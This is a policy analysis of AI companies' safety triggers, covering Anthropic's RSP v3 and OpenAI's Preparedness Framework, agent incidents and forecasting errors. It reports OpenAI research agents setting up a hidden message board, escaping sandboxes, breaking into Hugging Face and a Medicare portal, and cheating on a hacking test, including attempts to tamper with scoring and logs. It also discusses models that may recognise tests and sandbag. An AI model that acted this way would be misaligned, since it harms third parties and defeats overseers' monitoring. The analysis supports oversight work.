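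Some facts count in Anthropic's favor. If a model had crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue harmful goals of their own. It published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, and Karnofsky had been working on the new policy for a year. Still, nobody outside the company could have stopped it from removing a threshold when it was finding it difficult to rule out that its models had crossed it.

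Tests can also miss a capability by accident, and weak elicitation is one reason. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and more practised users might have learned more from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. In the computer-based study, some novices working with AI outscored AI systems working alone, so testing a model by itself can also understate the danger.

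A more recent difficulty is that models may recognise tests, and might then behave better than usual or deliberately perform worse. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger hidden capabilities. Since version 3, the policy has also included a warning that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. In the August report, Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviews the risk assessment. Such reviews may be useful, but they become harder to trust as models get better at recognising and manipulating tests.

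All of these weaknesses make missed alarms more likely. A burden of proof like version 2's offers some protection, since a company that knows its tests are weak should find it harder to argue that a model is safe. That protection is weaker when the company also judges its own argument.

### What version 3 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February. Anthropic justifies the change by the same worry about less careful competitors that motivated escape clauses, and adds that a developer that pauses alone can no longer do useful safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

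Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but dropped both its promise to pause and the series of future ASLs. It now recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, but does not promise to do so alone. It also replaced its two earlier research thresholds with one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

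In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the more dangerous of its internal ones. Each report must explain why the company thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. Anthropic also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, nonbinding goals that it will grade itself on.

An appendix to the policy still contains a conditional promise to delay. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model above the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise is a *two-signal trigger*, meaning that it uses both observed evidence and a forecast, in this case about other companies.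 The trigger seems unlikely to fire because Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models.

### Whether a promise its maker can revise binds anyone

Critics saw the rewrite as proof that the original commitment had been empty. They argued that if a company can change the rule whenever it becomes burdensome, a pause really depends on whether the company's leaders still want one. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Several distinguished between adjusting a safeguard after learning more, which they had expected, and removing the promised action from an if-then commitment.

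Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise and takes significant responsibility for the change. But he thinks rigid commitments are dangerous when nobody can foresee the circumstances they will apply to. They can force a company to spend heavily on the wrong safeguard, tempt staff to satisfy only the letter of a rule, and cause a backlash against safety work in general. He also denies that Anthropic could revise the policy at will, noting that this revision took a year of effort.

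In his view, the policy worked best when it set an ambitious but achievable goal, as with jailbreaks, and badly when the goal was out of reach. The Roadmap is meant to contain only ambitious but achievable goals, and it has had some success. Anthropic had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that at least matched all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026. However, a company that chooses achievable goals and grades itself will tend to meet them, and such goals give little guidance on what to do when a model needs safeguards that nobody can build in time.

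Karnofsky's reply explains why Anthropic might have been wrong to make the promise, but it does not really answer the critics' main point that outsiders could not rely on that promise. A year of internal effort is a real obstacle, but a much weaker one than a contract or a law. One critic also noted that new laws, such as California's SB 53, require companies to follow their own safety frameworks. A company that removes commitments from its framework therefore also reduces its legal obligations.

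In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund reach a more favourable view. They work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but write in a personal capacity. Their first reaction was rather negative, because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admits in a report that risk is high but defends the release, it will attract less attention than if it had broken a promise. They also worry that other companies, eleven of which have adopted similar frameworks, will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

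They became more positive after considering the alternatives. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise and then used its escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its own models added little to the overall risk. They think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on safety goals.

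Anthropic could also have relieved the pressure Karnofsky described by keeping the consequences and letting an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. He argues that outside review is still experimental and that few organisations have both the expertise and the necessary independence. This is a good reason to introduce outside review gradually, but doing so left the final decision with the company.

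### From observed to expected acceleration

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 was still the latest in November.

| Version | Date (2026) | Main changes affecting the triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Defines the research threshold by overall AI progress, as opposed to researchers' productivity. States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. |
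| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, request outside reviews. The trust must also approve the reviewers. |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons. A model must be able to replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Excludes cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. |

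The research threshold was the hardest to define. In version 3.4, a company-wide doubling in the rate of progress can meet it, if AI plausibly caused much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the rate squares the yearly improvement, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

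The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR examined the unredacted version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the policy's example, this would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that Anthropic had crossed it by then. She works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the unredacted report.

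Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In a filing on 26 October, it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it declared the research threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. In a document published the day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

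The trigger thus fired on a forecast. This probably gave Anthropic more lead time, since measurements only capture progress that has already happened, but it also made the decision harder to check. Zinner notes that the filing did not identify the future models, specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected or give a date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster.

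Anthropic removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review of a different part of the August report, although it could have vetoed or censored the review. But the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they had less to reveal.

The November declaration somewhat supports Karnofsky's claim that companies will be more candid when candour has milder consequences. Under version 2, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required security that he thought unattainable without something like a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own plan is to record critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour and publish its findings. Securities law may also have encouraged the disclosure, since companies can be sued for misleading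 investors. One case is not enough to tell which reason mattered more.

The policy also requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. Because Anthropic based its declaration on future models, it could argue that no current model had triggered this requirement. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive described the company's latest safety measures as voluntary.

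## OpenAI's early action on biology and its pauses after agent incidents

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to be dangerous in biology. A month later it released the first model it treated as dangerous in this way, with safeguards already running. In 2026 its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser) broke out of their test environments more than once. OpenAI then paused parts of its research. In the most serious case, it paused only after the agents had broken into another company's systems.

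### The biology forecast of June 2025

The rules come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. It sets two danger levels, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" in biology if it can give people with only basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

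Both levels are evidence triggers, but OpenAI promises to start work on the safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a level, before formally deciding whether it has. The framework is therefore a two-signal trigger in stages, in which a forecast starts the preparation and an assessment of the finished model governs its release. The framework does not define "likely" as a probability, so outsiders cannot tell when the forecast stage has begun. That matters less than it would for a pause, because a false alarm only means that OpenAI builds some safeguards sooner than it needed to.

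The framework also contains an escape clause, narrower than Karnofsky's. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. A company would find this clause harder to invoke than one that depends on how close a rival seems to be.

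OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High, but it gave no date or probability. It considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards. It was training its models to withhold step-by-step laboratory instructions from the general public, blocking answers that its filters flagged as unsafe, and tightening the security of its model weights. Early versions of these measures already covered models such as o3, which was still below High. Anthropic had activated its own biological safeguards four weeks earlier.

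ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, came out on 17 July, 29 days after the announcement. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said that as a precaution it was treating the model as High, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were suggestive at best. On one hard biology benchmark with only ten questions, the new model got 4 right and o3 got 1.5, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

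OpenAI gave 29 days of public notice, but its head start was longer because some of the safeguards were already running on o3. A company that waited for definitive evidence would not have acted in the seven months after ChatGPT agent's release. The closest thing to such evidence, a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, then found no clear benefit from AI on the core tasks, so it would not have prompted the company to act either. Nobody yet knows whether that company would have missed a real danger.

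*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had put the required security controls in place, and that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it had. Acting on a forecast does not remove this problem. An internal advisory group advises on whether a model has crossed a level and whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations.

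OpenAI took the same precaution in biology with its GPT-5 reasoning model. In December 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported a similar step for cybersecurity. These decisions had drawbacks, including less detailed answers for legitimate biologists, but none stopped OpenAI from training or selling a model. It is much easier to act on a forecast when the required action has such limited drawbacks.

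### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The events of 2026 tested more demanding responses. The table lists OpenAI's main decisions, and its last column refers to rules the company had published beforehand.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI had observed | What it did | Did a published rule require this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents misusing an internal service during a test | Let the test continue | No rule covered it |
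| 19–21 July | Break-ins at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI | Stopped the tests and paused many research runs | Only a review of safeguards |
| 7 August | Test results for Astra, an upcoming model | Paused Astra work that lacked new security controls | Yes, and perhaps a wider halt |
| 18 August (announced) | The July break-ins and the Astra results | Paused some training for two weeks | Partly |
| 20 September | A research model with limited internet access | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October | Not such a broad pause |
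| 18 November | The year's incidents | Published rules on offline training and automatic stops | No |

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many were not permitted to use the internet or contact one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the service to reach the internet.

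An internal team noticed some of this in late May. According to the company's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to a test whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of this response did not know that the message board existed or realise how much the agents' communication mattered.

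Agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and some looked for the answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

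The internet access of 26 May came 46 days before the break-in, and the alert of 27 June 14 days before. Staff can stop a test in far less than 14 days, so either signal would have met the timing condition. But OpenAI did not have a clear enough rule for stopping a test after such a signal. It accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and it has since been clarifying who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

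### The pauses of July and August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It also deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the attack. The Preparedness Framework did not require a pause, because its triggers are capability levels and a sandbox escape is not one of them. The nearest rule commits OpenAI to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

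A written rule did apply on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert judgement. Like Anthropic in May 2025, it treated uncertainty about a model's capabilities as a reason for caution.

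Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls and continued the rest under closer monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. That is a fair reading if the new controls were the missing standards, or if "cannot rule out" does not count as reaching the Critical level. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra.

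The framework allowed both readings because OpenAI had left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified in April 2025, expecting to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI was still promising a revision. When the "then" part of an if-then commitment is unfinished, a company with an interest in the outcome can decide what the trigger requires after it has fired.

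OpenAI made that promise in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI gave two reasons for pausing, the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results. No rule had set the length of the pause in advance, so outsiders cannot tell how long it would have paused for either reason alone. They learned of the two-week pause only after it ended.

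The same announcement introduced a more precise trigger. Monitoring software now examines the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. This uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when on-call staff let a test run because they saw no need to stop it.

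OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, leaving ample time for a response that takes about an hour. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had studied this incident closely and used what it learned to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour involved. Unfamiliar misbehaviour might not trigger an alert so early.

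On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published their own findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, including by trying to tamper with logs.

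OpenAI invited this scrutiny and, except where noted in the report, redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. But OpenAI also chose which dates counted as the incident. According to Redwood Research, these were 26 June to 13 July, which left out the late-May warnings. An outside review can check a company's account of an incident without showing whether the company should have acted sooner.

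### The September pause and the November rules

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the eleven-day pause. The incident seemed smaller than the July attack, and unauthorised internet access in May had not led to a general pause. The August rule on alerts could justify pausing the run involved, but no published rule called for a halt on this scale.

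On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues for a different arrangement. Training would stop by default, and developers would have to present evidence of safety in structured documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to "safety cases", the detailed arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

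The November paper turned some of the year's lessons into standing rules. OpenAI now trains its leading models offline, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Switching off the compromised service after the 27 June alert had taken eight days.

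The automatic stop is an evidence trigger that leaves little room for argument once it fires. But it depends on detection, and the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives. In July, OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems. A halt at OpenAI also cannot recover data that a model has already copied elsewhere.

### How long outsiders waited

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July, within about a day of noticing the activity. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. OpenAI published its full account of the late-May warnings on 26 August, three months after the agents first reached the internet.

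Other cases took even longer to disclose. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). For those two to four months, the government had no reason to look for the weakness or check who else had used it. OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misbehaviour by 16 October, according to Fortune, and most dated from May or June.

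On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It also set itself deadlines of six business days for publishing straightforward cases and twelve for cases that need a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations will generally take longer, although OpenAI may give a first notice before it finishes investigating.

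This order is understandable, because publishing details of a weakness before the affected organisation has fixed it could help attackers. But outsiders most need to act in cases that involve other organisations. A deadline for public disclosure does not determine how soon a company must privately warn the victim, and the Medicare case suggests that private warnings need their own deadline.

The delay before outsiders can respond has three parts:

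total delay = time to detect + time to classify + time to report.

A reporting deadline limits only the time between deciding that a breach counts and reporting it. If a company takes 60 days to notice a breach and 20 days to decide that it counts, shortening the deadline from 15 days to 3 cuts the total delay from 95 days to 83.

### What counts as a reportable incident

Two American states have made some incident reports compulsory, and the European Union has its own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of leading models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours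 after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to OpenAI's incidents in 2026.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
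- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could apply. It arguably did, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and tried to tamper with logs, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking skill, not of deception. A company that preferred not to report could answer that exploiting a software flaw is not deceiving the developer, or that the attack did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach fits the clause even less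 well, because an agent can break into a government portal without deceiving its developer. Australia's prime minister called that incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition. It covered a model acting without a user's request if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have fitted that wording more easily. Hochul and the legislature then agreed to bring the act largely into line with California's. New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it applies only to events that meet the narrower definition.

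OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its legal duties, says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. An event could therefore meet one definition but not the other.

Regulators could reduce the room for argument by listing events that anyone with the logs can check, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, entering another organisation's systems or switching off its monitoring. The company would not have to judge how close the event came to a catastrophe. Under this rule, the company would have had to report the internet access of 26 May as soon as staff noticed it, more than six weeks before the attack. The rule would also produce many reports about trivial events. Requiring only a short private notice to the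 regulator and the affected organisation, with a full report for serious cases, would keep that burden fairly low.

### Whether a small incident is a useful warning

The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", revealed causes that would have been very hard to forecast. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This suggested that agents would not give up on tasks that seemed impossible, and OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace such causes further, for example by searching training data for similar behaviour.

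The attack also made OpenAI willing to pause its research. The company had been able to observe its agents' unauthorised internet access since May, but it paused only after they had harmed somebody else. This supports using incidents as triggers, because they persuade people whom weaker signals do not, but it is also a reason not to rely on them, because three earlier and less harmful warnings had not led to an adequate response.

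Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. More capable agents might also succeed in altering the logs. If the first serious incident is irreversible, safeguards triggered only by serious harm would come too late to prevent it.

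The disagreement depends partly on how often small incidents happen compared with irreversible ones, and partly on whether anyone acts on them. Suppose that small incidents occur at a steady rate s, irreversible ones at a rate c, and that a fraction q of the small ones leads to an adequate response. If the events are independent, the chance that a useful warning comes first is

sq / (sq + c).

If small incidents are nine times as common as irreversible ones and every small incident leads to action, the chance that action comes before an irreversible incident is 90%. If only a third of small incidents lead to action, the chance falls to 75%. If more capable models then make irreversible incidents three times as frequent, with nothing else changed, it falls to 50%. These numbers are invented, and the formula is optimistic because it assumes that the response works as soon as it begins.

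Monitoring, clear stopping rules and broad reporting duties all raise q. OpenAI's q was clearly low in May and June. It was higher in September, when OpenAI stopped its leading work after a model gained limited internet access, but the earlier fixes were incomplete, since a model could still get online two months after the attack. None of these measures shows how fast c is rising. Past incidents provide little evidence of that when each new model can do things the last one could not, so a developer that relies on small incidents for warning still needs to forecast how long they will stay small.

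## The 2025 virology test that forecasters expected years later

In a 2025 study, biosecurity experts and superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most gave dates after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of their answers. Nobody is known to have tried to sway the forecasters, so the case shows that forecasts can be years too late even without the deliberate distortion that other experiments have examined.

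### The forecasters and the test

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the 46, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% of the whole group had a doctorate. The superforecasters had qualified through strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, but forecasting geopolitics is a different skill from forecasting technology.

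Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then re-estimated the risk for each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had achieved a stated result by the first quarter of 2026. They also predicted when AI would achieve such results and how much certain safeguards would help.

One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 279 questions written and reviewed by virology experts. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent AI model, the test covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The questions concern work that could serve both medicine and weapons, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Even experts scored only 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images.

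The scenario set the bar at the best result among five teams of virologists, which is one of several things "expert level" could mean. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reports that GPT-4o, an older model than o3, matched the median virologist on the test. A later model scored 52.0%, and SecureBio found that it was the first OpenAI model to beat every individual expert who had taken the test. Any of these three models could have set off a trigger that just said "expert level".

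### The estimates

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The superforecasters gave similar estimates. The extra 1.2 percentage points, multiplied by the minimum of 100,000 deaths, come to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, which would justify quite expensive safeguards.

To assess safeguards, the institute asked for *conditional forecasts*, which estimate the probability of an event if people take a stated course of action. These forecasts assumed a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their leading models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. These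 measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The 0.4% estimate does not apply to the virology scenario, where the safeguards might be more or less effective.

Experts and superforecasters both expected AI not to reach the VCT level until about 2030 or later. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the large jump in estimated risk prompted the researchers to check how current models compared. They worked with SecureBio and found that o3 already matched the top team. AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen levels, which was strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

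### A trigger set at two years

Suppose a government had adopted a rule to act when the median forecast was that AI would match the top team within two years. The institute describes the expected date both as 2030 and as after 2030, so the table includes two dates. The table assumes that the forecasters never change their forecasts.

| Signal | Fires in | Delay after the test result |
|---|---|---|
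| VCT result for o3 | April 2025 | none |
| Forecast with a median of January 2030 | January 2028 | 33 months |
| Forecast with a median of January 2031 | January 2029 | 45 months |

If the forecasters' date is E years too late and the rule looks W years ahead, then

lead time = W − E.

The window W must be at least E + R to leave a response time of R. If safeguards took nine months, as in the earlier invented case, the window would have had to be between five and a half and six and a half years. A window that wide makes the government act about six years early whenever the forecasters are right. That may be fine for drafting a law on DNA screening, but few governments would accept it for a pause.

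A real scheme would ask the forecasters again. If it had done so in May 2025, they would presumably have seen o3's score and predicted earlier dates, and the trigger would have fired. But the forecast would only have repeated the test result a month late. It would have been useful only if it had changed sooner, in response to hints such as GPT-4o's performance. A test trigger with a safety buffer at the level of the median virologist could have used the same hint without a forecast, if somebody had run the test in time.

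Anthropic and OpenAI acted more quickly. Anthropic introduced biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI issued a public warning in June. OpenAI's warning was also a forecast, but a short-term one made by people who could see unreleased models.

### The wider record on AI progress

One late forecast could be bad luck, but the Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record from its 2022 tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to have known answers. The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from that panel with what happened. Todd is a member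 of the panel.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three language-model benchmarks (2022 tournament) | Average chance of about 30% from experts and 12% from superforecasters | Models reached the scores | Too slow |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% from experts, 2.3% from superforecasters | July 2025 | Too slow |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
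| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Effect of AI on GDP and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect | About right |

Mathematics produced the largest errors. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem like these was about 2054. A two-year trigger based on that survey would have fired in 2052. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were closer, with the median expert giving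 a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

AI systems that make forecasts have not fixed this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of general questions. Yet Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recounts that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. General forecasting skill seems to carry over poorly to questions about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than the experts did, though the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

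Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a score, just as going from 10% to 20% does, so a model that scores very low may be only a few doublings from a good result. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

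These misses are correlated. If AI as a whole advances faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue all fail, so ten bad forecasts may amount to one surprise. Alexander notes that some specialists doubt there is a problem at all. But forecasts have missed in the same direction for several years, including in the 2021 to 2023 exercise that Sarma and colleagues described, so it would be unwise to treat the pattern as chance.

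Some evidence suggests that forecasts over shorter periods do better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a separate survey of forecasts for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. This helps a scheme that keeps asking forecasters for new estimates, because a two-year trigger can work even if early forecasts for 2030 are wrong, provided forecasters correct them by 2028.

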